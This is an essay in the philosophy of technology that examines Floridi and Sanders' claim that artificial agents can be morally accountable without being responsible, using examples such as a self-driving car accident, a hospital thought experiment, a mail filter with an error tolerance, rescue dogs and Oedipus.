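# Accountability without responsibility: can a machine answer for harm it cannot be blamed for?

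## What it means to be responsible, accountable or to blame

Defenders of accountability without responsibility, a position in the philosophy of technology, hold that a computer program or robot can be the source of a good or evil act, and that people can treat it as the source, even though praising or blaming it would make no sense. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets out this position. It is easy to misread because "accountable" and "responsible" each have several ordinary meanings, and a machine may satisfy one of them while falling well short of another.

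A road accident shows how the meanings differ. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a car with an automated driving system and list the parties behind it: the driver, the manufacturer, a company that supplies the digital systems, another that supplies the machine learning (software that derives its own rules from data), other drivers whose journeys provide the data, a standards agency, a traffic regulator and the body that licenses drivers. New data can change how the car drives from one moment to the next. Suppose that after one such change the car swerves at a shadow and injures a cyclist.

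The swerve caused the cyclist's injury, and a software change that no engineer chose caused the swerve. The cyclist can fairly ask the manufacturer, and perhaps the driver, to explain what happened, whether or not either did wrong. There may be nobody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the people in such a network can act wrongly and still have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could reasonably have predicted the outcome. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. The law largely settles who pays, and a manufacturer or insurer may owe the cyclist money even if nobody was at fault. Deciding what to change is often easiest, because engineers can withdraw the software that night, before anyone has settled who must explain, who is to blame or who pays.

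### Praise and blame

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible" in 1968, and all of them apply to the accident. The driver has role-responsibility, the duties that come with driving. The swerve has causal responsibility for the injury. An ordinary adult has capacity-responsibility, the ability to understand and control what she does. Whoever must answer to the law has liability-responsibility.

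To be morally responsible for an act is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge a person morally responsible is to attribute certain powers and capacities to her and to see her act as arising in the right way from her use of them. Causing an outcome is therefore not enough. A young child can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and so can an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. The phrase can also refer to an obligation to act, as when somebody says that the United States "has a moral responsibility" to assist Ukraine, but whether a machine could be to blame is a question about acts already done.

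Philosophers usually call someone responsible only if she knew enough and had enough control. Some list three conditions, separating freedom to choose from causal influence over the outcome; "control" covers both here. Miller notes in *The Epistemic Condition* that control has received most of the attention, and knowledge has received its share only recently. How much knowledge is required remains unsettled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes candidates ranging from awareness that one's conduct is wrong, all things considered, to the mere capacity to be aware of the features that make it wrong.

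Even computers that did not learn made the knowledge condition hard to apply. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients over two years and contributed to three deaths. One operator testified that she missed an overdose because she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to place the blame on any single person because the software had errors, the testing was poor, and the follow-up on accident reports was inadequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) also discusses a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, onto the internet, where it multiplied far faster than he had expected. In 1990 the computer ethicist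 Batya Friedman asked whether he had really been negligent if he could not have anticipated the result. Hardly anyone would accept that excuse today. Responsibility depends on what a person ought to have known as well as what she did know, and that standard rises with experience. The makers of learning machines, too, will be able to say "nobody could have foreseen it" only for a limited time.

Control is the more disputed condition. On one common account, a person controls an act if she could have done otherwise. But if the past and the laws of nature fix every event, as determinists hold, it is hard to see how anyone could have done otherwise. Compatibilists, who think that responsibility survives determinism, answer that a person acts freely unless he is compelled, for instance by someone locking him up or holding a gun to him. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility does not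 require the ability to do otherwise. In his example, Jones is considering some act, and Black, who wants him to perform it, will interfere with Jones's thinking if he shows signs of refusing. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics still doubt that the example removes every alternative.

Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their acts even if those acts are fully caused. If they are right, it is not enough to argue, as people sometimes do, that a program can't be blamed because its code and inputs determine what it does. The reason must instead be that the program lacks something else that people have.

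One candidate for what makes someone open to blame is a will that can be good or ill towards others. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) drew attention to the emotions through which people hold one another responsible, such as resentment and gratitude, which he called reactive attitudes. If two people do you the same injury, one by accident and the other out of contempt, you will resent the second in a way that you would not reasonably resent the first. Similarly, a benefit that reaches you by accident does not call for the thanks that a kindness does. On Strawson's view, these feelings respond to the quality of the other person's will.

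Resentment can be out of place for two reasons. The person may be responsible in general but have an excuse on this occasion, or she may be someone to whom the full range of these feelings does not properly apply. The Open University's teaching material on the lecture gives a child and an addict as examples of the second kind. Strawson thought it appropriate to take "the objective attitude" towards such people, which means managing, treating or training them without resentment. The cyclist may well be furious with the car. But if the car has no will, her anger has no proper object, and the engineers who go over its software are taking an almost purely objective attitude.

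The case for blaming machines looks stronger under a rival to Strawson's theory. Moritz Schlick in 1930 and J. J. C. Smart in 1961 treated blame as a tool for changing future conduct. For Schlick, asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish or reward so that the punishment or reward has its effect. A learning program whose behaviour shifts in response to reward comes close to fitting that description. It may not fully fit, because both men wrote of giving an agent a motive, and it is debatable whether a numerical reward is one. The theory also faces a well-known objection from R. Jay Wallace, who argued that it leaves out the attitude in blame, which looks back to a particular wrongdoer. Critics have added that it could in exceptional cases justify blaming people known to be innocent. If this objection is sound, altering a machine so that it does better next time is sensible but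 does not amount to blaming it.

### Three senses of "accountable"

In its weakest sense, to be accountable for something is to be its source. Suppose a woman with no symptoms brings influenza into her office and her colleagues fall ill. Tracing the illness to her matters for stopping the spread, but nobody thinks she did wrong. Most English speakers would call her the cause of the illness rather than "accountable" for it. Floridi and Sanders, however, call an agent accountable if it is the source of a morally qualifiable action, meaning one that can cause good or evil, regardless of what, if anything, was in the agent's mind. This sense can be called source accountability.

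The more usual sense is answerability, which means owing other people an explanation. A friend who arrives an hour late for dinner owes one even if her train was cancelled. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that people can ask for such explanations without any threat of blame, because they want to understand each other's reasons. The legal philosopher John Gardner regarded the ability to give them as the core of being a reflective person in society. Officials owe the public a more formal kind of explanation. Software can make both kinds harder to give, for instance when a doctor relies on a diagnostic program and cannot tell her patient why it gave its result. A log of the program's operations may help her, but on Gardner's view the duty to explain is still hers, since she is the one who can connect what she did with reasons.

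To be accountable can also mean to be liable to sanction. A footballer who commits a bad foul gets a red card and misses the next match. This sense is the closest to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral responsibility, philosophers write far more about blame than about praise partly because judging somebody blameworthy often brings a penalty.

These senses can conflict in practice. Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote on computing and accountability in the 1990s, distinguished accountability, in the sense of answerability, from liability. She saw liability as a search for someone to blame and to compensate the victim, after which everyone else may be let off. Accountability extends to everyone connected with the outcome, so the tester and the manager still have to answer after the company has paid. She also counted people's readiness to blame the computer among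 the barriers to accountability. This worry applies to the source sense. "The software is accountable for the crash" may mean only that the crash came from the software, which is often true and can be useful to know. But a listener who takes the word in Nissenbaum's sense will think the software has taken over somebody's duty to answer.

### Why the standard answer was no

Nissenbaum's concern with people who evade accountability was typical of early computer ethics, the study of the moral problems of computing. A smaller group of writers had begun to consider the machine itself. William Bechtel published a paper on attributing responsibility to computer systems in 1985. Peter Danielson's book on "artificial morality" and James Gips's essay on working towards an ethical robot followed in the 1990s, and Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to any future artificial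 moral agent" in 2000. *Artificial Evil*, which Floridi and Sanders wrote before their paper on artificial agents, argued that computer ethics deserved study in its own right and treated artificial evil as one of its new problems.

In 1997 Daniel Dennett asked whether HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could be to blame for its actions. Dennett called something an intentional system if we can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. He thought that many computers already qualified, but that they lacked the higher-order ability to have beliefs about their own beliefs. He held that a machine with that ability, which HAL has in the film, could be morally responsible.

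Most philosophers denied that computers were moral agents, at least the computers that then existed. They argued that a moral agent is responsible for what it does, and that responsibility requires a mind with beliefs, intentions and some grasp of right and wrong. Computers, they said, have no minds, so no computer is a moral agent.

Ordinary philosophical usage supported the first step. Brey (2014) finds three features in existing definitions of a moral agent: it can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to keep to moral standards; and it is "morally responsible" for its actions and "accountable" for their consequences. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* treats "accountable" and "morally responsible" as synonyms, and presents this as a comparatively uncontroversial claim about concepts. Critics of machine agency concentrated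 on the later steps, arguing that computers lack mental states, common sense, emotion or empathy.

Dennett disagreed with the third step, though more with future machines in mind than those of his day. Floridi and Sanders could grant that computers have no minds and cannot be blamed, because they rejected the first step and held that something can be a moral agent, and accountable as a source, without being responsible. They knew they were breaking with a long tradition. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* traces the habit of asking whether such agents have mental states or feelings back at least to Montaigne and Descartes, and offers "mind-less morality" as a way to avoid the question. Their proposal is more than a new use of the word "agent" only if calling something a moral agent lets people do something that calling it a cause does not, and that depends on which things count as moral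 agents.

### Artificial agents and levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders define an artificial agent as a machine or program that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Interactive means that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, as the car does when its sensors register a cyclist and it brakes. Autonomous means that it can also change state without a stimulus. Adaptable means that it can change the rules by which it passes from one state to another, as the car does if it starts braking earlier at a junction after a month of near misses. Moral philosophers often use "autonomous" for a person who acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own, but this definition does not require that of the car.

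Whether something has these abilities depends on what an observer takes into account. A level of abstraction is the set of observable features that someone chooses to use in describing a system. A resident who watches the junction from her window can record the car's position, speed and signals, and at that level its driving changes over the weeks, so it looks adaptable. An engineer who also has the code and the stored data may find one fixed procedure applied throughout to a growing amount of data. Floridi and Sanders accept that the same car can therefore be an agent under the first description but not under the second, and they say the same of moral agents.

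## The two hospital agents: how the separation is made

Floridi and Sanders argue that a machine can be a moral agent by imagining a hospital ward seen through a security camera. Two agents, H and W, care for the patients. Each responds to a patient by recording facts about her health, adjusts the room temperature without being prompted, and revises its procedures after treatments succeed or fail. H and W are therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Then H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but the footage does not show which.

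The case depends on the reader being unable to tell which agent is human, so Floridi (2013) leaves this open when he restates the argument in *The Ethics of Information*. A reader might take H to stand for "human" and W for "webbot", a word Floridi uses for programs such as mail filters, which would make the human the killer.

By his criterion, an agent is a moral agent if and only if it can perform a morally qualifiable action, meaning one that can cause good or evil. Killing a patient can cause evil and curing one can cause good, so H and W are both moral agents. Since one of them is artificial, some artificial agents are moral agents. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to name something the human has and the machine lacks that would not appear on film.

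The 2013 version of the criterion also equates causing good or evil with decreasing or increasing "metaphysical entropy", Floridi's term for a kind of non-being, in the "infosphere", his term for the whole informational environment. The case of H and W does not depend on this theory, but a writer who quotes the 2013 criterion in full also adopts the theory.

Strictly, the conclusion does not need the camera either, because under the criterion a machine that kills a patient is a moral agent even if everyone on the ward can see that it is a machine. The camera puts the burden of proof on the objector. Floridi compares the set-up to Alan Turing's test for intelligence, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a partner who may be a person or a computer. He expects the objector to argue that if the camera's view were adequate, artificial agents would count as moral agents, which is unacceptable,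 so the view must be inadequate. He replies that this argument works only if the objector can show why counting artificial agents as moral agents is unacceptable.

Footage that does not distinguish a human from a machine may not distinguish a murder from a dosing error either, and nobody infers that murder and error are morally the same. Floridi could answer this objection, because he holds that people always choose a level of abstraction for a reason and have to justify that reason. A ward manager who must stop H before it reaches the next patient needs only what the camera shows. A jury needs to know what H had in mind, if it had anything in mind. So the case establishes that one moral task, finding what is doing the harm and stopping it, is the same for both the human and the machine, but not that the two are morally alike. That is a smaller claim than the one Floridi draws, but the separation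 of accountability from responsibility rests on it. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* rejects the whole attempt to make moral agents out of levels of abstraction and threshold functions, and other critics object that agency becomes relative to the description chosen, or too widely shared.

### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi considers four proposals about what the footage leaves out, and he deals with three of them briefly. One is that machines have no goals. He answers that an observer could add goal-directed behaviour to the list of features and both H and W would display it, so goals do not tell them apart. Another is that a moral agent must mean what it does and be aware of doing it. He answers that intentional states are "nice but unnecessary". Nobody watching from outside has guaranteed access to them, even in people, and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes,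 would still count human beings as sources of well-being and misery if they turned out to be zombies with no inner life. The third is that machines are not free. He answers that they are non-deterministic and pass the usual test of freedom, since they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. This answer is the weakest, because a learning program may look non-deterministic only when the observer has left its stored data out of the description, and it is unclear what "chosen" means for something that may have no intentions. He did not need this answer, because he goes on to grant that machines are not open to blame, and freedom matters most for blame.

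### The responsibility objection

The remaining objection, which Floridi considers the only one with real strength, is that an artificial agent cannot be responsible for its actions. He agrees that praising or blaming an artificial agent would be "ridiculous", and notes that nobody scolds an iPhone app. He denies only that this prevents an artificial agent from being a moral agent.

Floridi starts by observing that people use words such as "responsible" and "blame" to educate one another, to change behaviour and sometimes to prepare for an afterlife. Words with these uses unsurprisingly fit machines badly, but this does not settle whether a machine was the source of a harm. He says that engineers who rework a harmful program are not punishing it, any more than people punish a river when they raise its banks.

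He then asks what "not responsible" means here and, much as Strawson did, separates having an excuse from being something that blame does not fit at all. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabeled the bottle has an excuse, so blaming her would be unfair, whereas blaming the bottle would make no sense. The objector means that machines are like the bottle, so calling one guilty would be confused even if it had the information and the alternatives that would make blame fair. On this view, something is a moral agent only if it could in principle stand trial, and a machine that kills a patient is merely a cause of her death.

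Floridi separates identifying a moral agent from evaluating it as responsible, so that which agent did it is one question and whether that agent deserves blame is another. In his account, the objector understands the difference but thinks that identification without responsibility is empty. On this view, if it makes no sense to blame the thing that killed the patient, there is nothing more to say about it morally, and we may as well treat "moral agent" and "morally responsible agent" as synonyms.

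According to Floridi, this view wrongly assumes that all prescriptive talk, meaning talk about what ought to be done, comes down to working out who is responsible. He calls this assumption a "juridical fallacy", presumably because it makes all of morality resemble a trial. Parents correct children who are too young to blame, people recognise a rescue dog as the source of a good act, and Oedipus is still the source of his father's death although he tried to avoid it.

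Floridi adds that blaming is itself something one party does to another. If a court convicts H of a killing, H acted in the killing, but in the verdict the court acts on H. A philosopher who looks only at responsibility has therefore stopped asking what H did and started asking what others may do to H, which Floridi thinks is a typically Kantian move. H could be an unsuitable target for a verdict and still have done something morally important.

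He is right that many claims about what ought to happen have nothing to do with blame. But he also claims that they require us to identify moral agents, which does not follow. An engineer can say that a river's banks ought to be higher without supposing that the river is a moral agent. Similarly, an objector can agree that somebody ought to rework the machine on the ward and still deny that the machine is a moral agent.

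The best reply is that people can hold a machine, unlike a river, to standards of conduct. Floridi applies this idea to the 1992 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Sixteen of the code's 24 imperatives guide the behaviour of individual members, and he finds that fifteen of these make sense for artificial agents, including the duties to avoid harm and to respect privacy. Engineers could write many of them into an agent's specification, he argues. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding of computing, and he doubts that one can reasonably expect this of every human software engineer either. Nobody could write a specification for a river, so machines do differ from rivers in this respect. It is less clear that all fifteen duties keep their full meaning when applied to machines. One of them is to accept and provide professional review,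 which for a mail filter can hardly mean more than that people can inspect it.

### The definitions

Having separated identification from evaluation, Floridi defines an agent as morally accountable for x if it is the source of x and x is morally qualifiable. Accountability is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because an agent responsible for x must also have the right intentional states.

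If H is a human who killed the patient on purpose, H is both accountable and responsible. If H is a machine, or a human who took every care and killed her by accident, H is accountable but not responsible. Floridi treats HAL 9000, the film computer that Dennett discussed, in the same way. HAL is accountable for the deaths it causes if it meets the conditions for being an agent, but it is open to blame only if, as in science fiction, it also has a mental and intentional life. Floridi and Dennett therefore agree that blame requires a mind of some kind, though Floridi's definition leaves open which intentional states are required.

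The separation was also new in Floridi and Sanders's own work. In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (2001), they still wrote that moral evil implies responsibility, and hence enough information, freedom and intentionality. They contrasted it with natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods, and proposed artificial evil as a third kind because harm done by autonomous programs fitted neither well. Once they separated accountability from responsibility, they could count a program as a moral agent outright.

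### A mail filter with a tolerance of 2 per cent

We can know that an agent is the source of an action without knowing whether the agent is good or bad. To judge whether it is good, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function, which takes the values of all the features an observer has chosen to record and returns a single value. People set a tolerance, and the agent counts as morally good if the function never returns a value above it.

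For a filter that sorts a company's incoming mail and adapts to its users' corrections, Floridi suggests the percentage of misfiled messages as the threshold function, counting both genuine messages hidden and junk let through. If the company sets the tolerance at 2 per cent and the filter misfiles 14 of the first 1,000 messages (1.4 per cent), it is good. If it then misfiles 31 of the next 1,000 (3.1 per cent), it is bad. A rate of exactly 2 per cent would still count as good. The filter's inner workings do not affect these verdicts, so a clerk who sorted the same post with the same results would be judged the same way.

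The verdict depends on several choices besides the 2 per cent, as some variations on the example show.

| What the company counts | Errors | Rate | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 1,000 messages | 14 | 1.4% | good |
| Next 1,000 messages | 31 | 3.1% | bad |
| All 2,000 messages | 45 | 2.25% | bad |
| First 50 messages, if two of the 14 errors fall there | 2 | 4% | bad |
| First 1,000, if 4 of the 14 errors hid genuine mail and each of these counts five times | 30 (weighted) | 3% | bad |

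The fourth row is a problem for the current definition, which requires that the function not exceed the tolerance "at any time". A filter that misfiles the first message has an error rate of 100 per cent at that moment. If the tolerance is a percentage, somebody has to decide how many messages to wait for before applying it.

Another of Floridi's examples includes such a waiting period. Menace, a device that Donald Michie described in 1961, learns to play noughts and crosses. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it has to move, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. An operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random, removes the beads that led to a defeat, and adds more of the same colours after a draw or a win, so that losing moves eventually disappear. Floridi imagines a computer game with something like Menace as the opponent, and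 calls the software unethical if it still loses after a set number of games. He admits that this takes "a little contrivance". The harm is that players win too easily, which might ruin the market for the game and would deprive them of a real contest. But the example shows how to judge an agent that starts badly and improves.

The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* states the test differently. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. This wording suits actions that an observer can judge one at a time, but a percentage applies only to a series of actions. Floridi says that any misfiling can count as a bad action, but recommends using the percentage to judge the filter itself, because the filter keeps adapting. A good filter may therefore commit 14 bad actions in 1,000.

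Floridi and Sanders noted in 2001 that it is hard to infer from bad actions that an agent is bad. If we call an agent wicked when most of its actions or intentions are evil, we must either limit the judgement to a period or predict what the agent will do next. With a tolerance, an agent can be bad even if most of its actions are not. The filter that misfiled 31 messages is bad because it exceeded its tolerance, although it handled the other 969 correctly.

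The verdict "bad" justifies the company in altering, disconnecting or deleting the filter. It does not justify blaming the filter. On its own, it also does not show that any person did wrong, or entitle a customer whose message vanished to an explanation or compensation.

Floridi says that the tolerance comes from "human agents exercising ethical judgements", who in the example work for the company. When they settled on 2 per cent, they accepted in advance that the filter might misfile up to 20 messages in every 1,000. The filter still counts as good even if one of its 14 errors hid a letter about a hospital appointment. Whoever gave that letter the same weight as a stray advertisement made a moral judgement, and the people who lose mail may have had no say in it. A complaint that the standard is too lax is therefore a complaint against the people who set it. Floridi presents the tolerance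 as the part that humans set, but they also choose the function, and the last row of the table shows that this choice alone can reverse the verdict.

### Is it more than being a cause?

Being accountable here means being the source of something good or evil, but it requires more than being a cause. Floridi starts from a very broad notion of an agent, as anything that initiates a change or exerts power on its surroundings. He notes that this does not distinguish a human being from an earthquake, so he adds the three conditions. To illustrate them, he imagines watching various things through a camera for thirty seconds. A rock meets none of the conditions. A pendulum is only autonomous, and a postbox is only interactive. A juggernaut, a huge processional vehicle, is interactive and autonomous but does not adapt. A human being meets all three. So H is accountable for the patient's death, but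 a rock that fell on her would not be.

Accountability is therefore causation by a particular kind of thing, with a particular kind of result, and neither condition requires anything like fault. In their 2001 paper, Floridi and Sanders said that an unaware, healthy carrier of a disease acts as a natural agent, which put the harm such a carrier does alongside that of floods. Under the later definition, the office worker who passes on influenza before she has any symptoms seems to be morally accountable for infecting her colleagues, if infecting them is something she does. A reader could take this as progress, since it treats her like any other source of harm, or as a sign that the definition is too broad.

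Brey argues that artefacts can have important moral roles without being moral agents, and that calling them agents obscures how they differ from people. He could agree with nearly everything Floridi wants to say about the mail filter, including that its errors matter morally and that somebody should correct them. The dispute continues in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026), which weighs Floridi's view against the standard account of moral agency.

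The best defence of a separate term is that the remedy depends on the kind of cause. If a faulty power supply stops a patient's ventilator, a technician replaces the power supply and no further action is needed. A filter that changes its own rules can meet the tolerance in March and exceed it in April without anyone touching it, so its users need a standard and have to keep checking the filter against it. This difference justifies having a word for causes of this kind, but it does not show that the word should be "accountable".

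The choice of the word "accountable" matters because most people take it to mean having a duty to explain what one did. The definition drops that duty, at least for the agent it calls accountable. It applies to both H and W, though neither speaks on the footage, and a machine may have no reasons to give.

Floridi can reply that the duty still exists and that other people have it. He insists that responsibility is not a redundant concept, and says we need to understand it better as it applies to the creators of artificial agents. Identifying the machine as the source then starts an inquiry. The hospital learns whose records to examine and which tolerance to question, and the staff still owe the patient's family an explanation. This is a good answer as long as the inquiry goes on. But Floridi also counts it as an advantage of his view that people can "stop the regress" of looking for a responsible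 individual whenever something evil happens. Once the search stops, calling the machine "accountable" invites the misunderstanding that worried Nissenbaum, and calling it the "source" would mislead the family less.

### The supervisor problem

Suppose H is a trainee, and her supervisor left her alone with a drug pump she had never used. Most people would hold the supervisor at least partly responsible for the patient's death. The definitions seem to rule this out, because responsibility requires accountability, accountability requires being the source, and H was the source of the killing. The result is worse if H is a machine that the supervisor put on the ward, because the supervisor is still not responsible and now nobody else is either.

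One could quickly avoid the problem by reading Floridi's definition literally. He says that an agent is accountable "if" it is the source, whereas he uses "if and only if" to define a morally qualifiable action, so an agent could also be accountable in some other way. But then the definition no longer states what accountability is, and saying that accountability is necessary for responsibility means little.

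A better reply is to be careful about what x stands for. The supervisor was the source of the decision to leave H alone with the pump, not of the fatal dose. That decision was morally qualifiable because it could cause evil, and if she made it knowing that H was untrained, she had the intentional states that blame requires. She can therefore be responsible for her own act while H is accountable for the dose. The reply works equally well for a machine, because somebody chose to put it on the ward and somebody set its tolerance.

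The drawback is that the supervisor is responsible for leaving H alone but not, strictly, for the death. Another supervisor who did the same thing on a night when no patient was harmed would be equally responsible. Some people will think this is right, since both supervisors behaved in the same way, but the patient's family may find it evasive.

Floridi and Sanders could instead let an action have several sources, since their 2001 paper describes an action as starting from "one or more" of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a causal connection between the person and the outcome among the common conditions of moral responsibility, and the supervisor clearly has one. She would then be a source of the death itself, alongside H, and so would the engineer who designed the pump and the manager who hired H. Their different intentional states would still determine which of them deserves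 blame, but the word "source" would be much less useful for picking out the agent that somebody needs to stop.

Changing what x stands for is therefore the better repair, but it does not cover every case. Suppose the supervisor had forgotten that H was new. She did not intend to run a risk and had no belief about one. If the right intentional states include awareness of the danger, she is not responsible, though an attentive supervisor who knowingly ran the same risk would be. As in the case of the experimental worm, what she ought to have known has to count too. Even a supervisor who did everything properly must, after the death, find out what happened, explain it to the family and change the training. In Hart's terms, these duties are her role-responsibility, which does not depend on being the source of anything. Floridi's definitions do not cover this sense of responsibility, which includes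 most of the duty to give an account.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, separates the user's view of an artificial agent from the designer's. If nobody can modify the table that controls the agent, a person who takes the designer's view can tell it from a human one. The paper concludes that such an agent is not a moral agent and that the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. This in effect answers the argument from the camera footage, since the designer can see what the footage leaves out.

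Floridi grants that the traditional view, which holds only the programmers accountable, is often perfectly appropriate, but he thinks it fails as a general rule. Software is written by teams, and their managers' decisions may matter as much as their own. The teams build on components of uncertain origin, other people maintain the result for years, and some programs are written by other programs. He concludes that these difficulties are insurmountable for anyone who holds that an accountable human being can always be found. But they are difficulties in tracing who made a program, so they do not arise for the supervisor, who is named on the ward's rota and decided that H could work alone.

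## Children, rescue dogs and Oedipus: sources of good and evil that nobody blames

A court could try the supervisor for leaving a trainee alone with the pump, but it could not try a machine. Floridi thinks the machine can still be a moral agent. In support, he points to small children, search-and-rescue dogs and Oedipus, and says that in each case people recognise the source of a good or evil act without holding it responsible. If he is right about even one case, something can be a moral agent without being open to blame. He would still need to show that something can be a moral agent without a mind, because the machine on the ward may not have one.

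### Small children

Good parents tell a three-year-old who bites her brother that biting is wrong, although they know she is not yet responsible. Floridi infers that they already identify her as the source of a moral action. His wording is a little awkward, because he says both that parents engage in "moral-evaluation practices" with such children and that the children are not yet subject to moral evaluation. Presumably he means the parents evaluate the bite and not the child.

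An opponent will say that parents correct a child because she is going to become responsible, and that correcting her helps to bring this about. Strawson described parents in roughly this way. The child is more and more able to feel resentment and gratitude and to be a proper object of them, so her parents' attitude shifts over the years from managing her towards treating her as an adult. Engineers who change a car's braking software are not helping the car to become responsible.

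This objection is good but not decisive. If the girl had an illness that would kill her before she grew up, her parents would still tell her not to bite, and it would be strange if they stopped. So correction does not depend entirely on her future. It also seems to depend on what she can take in now, since she can see that her brother is crying and be at least a little sorry. A mail filter adjusts its rules when someone moves a letter out of the junk folder, but nobody is telling the filter that it wronged the person who nearly missed the letter.

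Floridi foresaw that readers might treat children as an exception because they are potentially responsible, which is partly why he also uses the example of rescue dogs. He mentions only in his conclusion that law and society hold a child's guardians responsible for what she does. If children are the model for machines, somebody would have to answer for a machine until it could answer for itself, which might never happen. This fits badly with his hope that people can stop looking for a responsible individual whenever something evil happens.

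### Rescue dogs and guide dogs

Animals also matter to Floridi's larger project. He distinguishes moral agents, which can do good or evil, from moral patients, to which good or evil can be done. Kant and many Christian writers held that the two classes have the same members. Since the 1960s environmental ethicists have greatly enlarged the class of patients, but few people have tried to enlarge the class of agents. Floridi thinks this has left individual human beings with an enormous burden of responsibility, and he wants to restore some balance. According to the abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, animals can count as moral agents without displaying free will, emotions or mental states.

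Floridi's example is a dog that finds missing people. The people it finds are grateful, and they and its owner praise and reward it. Floridi does not rely on these rewards, which might only be training. He says that the search is a game for the dog and that it cannot be responsible for the outcome, but that it is one of the main players in a moral situation and we rightly identify it as a moral agent.

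Suppose the secret police borrow the dog to find a family in hiding. It plays the same game just as well and gets the same toy. By Floridi's criterion it is now the source of an evil act, though nothing about the dog has changed. The difference between the good search and the evil one comes from the people who gave the order. The dog is still a source in both cases, as a defender of the criterion can say, but then being a source tells us very little about the dog.

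The example also depends on a claim about the dog's mind, which is what Floridi left out of the hospital case. No camera shows that a search is a game to the dog. We believe it because we think dogs enjoy and want things. A drone that learns to spot body heat might find the same walker in the snow, but few people would be tempted to call the drone a moral agent. I suspect the example persuades us because we think the dog has a mind.

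John Sullins uses guide dogs to reach a stronger conclusion in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006). He thinks the usual view of technology, in which a person uses a tool and we blame the user if there is a victim, is too simple. People have bred dogs for their own purposes for millennia, so a guide dog is a kind of technology, but when it leads a blind person safely across a road we praise both the trainer and the dog. Sullins also doubts that every robot is a mere tool. He wrote that no robot of his time was as "cognitively robust" as a guide dog, but that some already had more in common with the dog than with a hammer.

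Sullins gives two reasons for thinking that a good guide dog is praiseworthy in itself. The first is that a thing that performs its function well has the same moral value as the actions it makes possible. This applies to robots, but also to hammers and a blind person's white stick. The second, which he admits is more contentious, is that animals have wants and a well-being of their own, enough to give a dog moral rights and perhaps some small responsibilities. This does separate dogs from hammers, but it would cover a robot only if the robot had wants of its own. Programs can now hold conversations and write software, which no dog can do, but this second argument depends on wants rather than skills.

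Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders, but Floridi's rescue dog is a moral agent with no responsibility at all, whereas Sullins ties a robot's moral agency to responsibility. He requires that nobody else directly control the robot, that people can explain its actions only by ascribing good or bad intentions to it, and that its actions make sense only if it has a responsibility to someone. Its intentions and beliefs may be merely apparent. Sullins says a robot nurse that met these conditions would be a moral agent with both rights and responsibilities. Its programmers would be partly responsible for what it did, much as parents are a factor in their children's decisions. Sullins therefore brings back some of the responsibility that Floridi wanted to leave out, and he needs to explain what it would mean to hold the robot nurse to it.

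Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, accepts that the guide dog shares responsibility with its trainer but denies that a robot could. She argues that a dog has a nature before anyone trains it, whereas people make every part of a machine. Her evidence is that dogs of one breed tend to behave alike even when raised in different homes. This is a poor example, because people made the breeds. Balogh fairly replies to a version of this objection that breeders and trainers work on biological material they did not create and cannot completely reshape.

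She has more difficulty with machines that learn. She answers that designers set the conditions under which a machine learns, and she quotes Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who wrote in 2018 that people have complete knowledge of how a robot's circuits work and that human coders wrote its software. But the engineers who train a large neural network can know all the circuitry and code and still be unable to say why the trained system gave a particular answer. It is also not obvious why having a nature that people did not design should make something responsible. Wolves and mosquitoes have such natures, and they are not responsible for what they do. If scientists one day assembled a human embryo from scratch, the woman who grew from it would surely be as responsible for her actions as anyone else.

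Balogh's practical worry is more convincing. If the public came to see robots as sharing responsibility, someone could hijack a spouse's self-driving car, kill the spouse for the life insurance, and then blame the car. Floridi's definitions would not excuse the killer, who took control of the car and meant to kill. But Balogh worries that people might be confused enough to accept the excuse, and the word "accountable" could add to the confusion.

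### Oedipus

An oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father and marry his mother. He leaves Corinth to get away from the couple he believes are his parents. He then kills a stranger in a quarrel at a crossroads and later marries the widowed queen of Thebes, not knowing that they are his real parents. Floridi treats Oedipus as an adult who did his best to avoid an evil and committed it anyway. He says we do not hold Oedipus responsible, but Oedipus is still accountable as the only source of the evil. Floridi calls this tension the definition of the tragic.

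Oedipus is the wrong kind of example for Floridi's purpose. He is an ordinary responsible adult who did not know who the stranger was, and if he had known, everyone would blame him. By Floridi's own distinction, he has an excuse, whereas blame does not apply to a machine at all. We therefore cannot conclude anything from his case about a machine that could not be blamed however much it knew.

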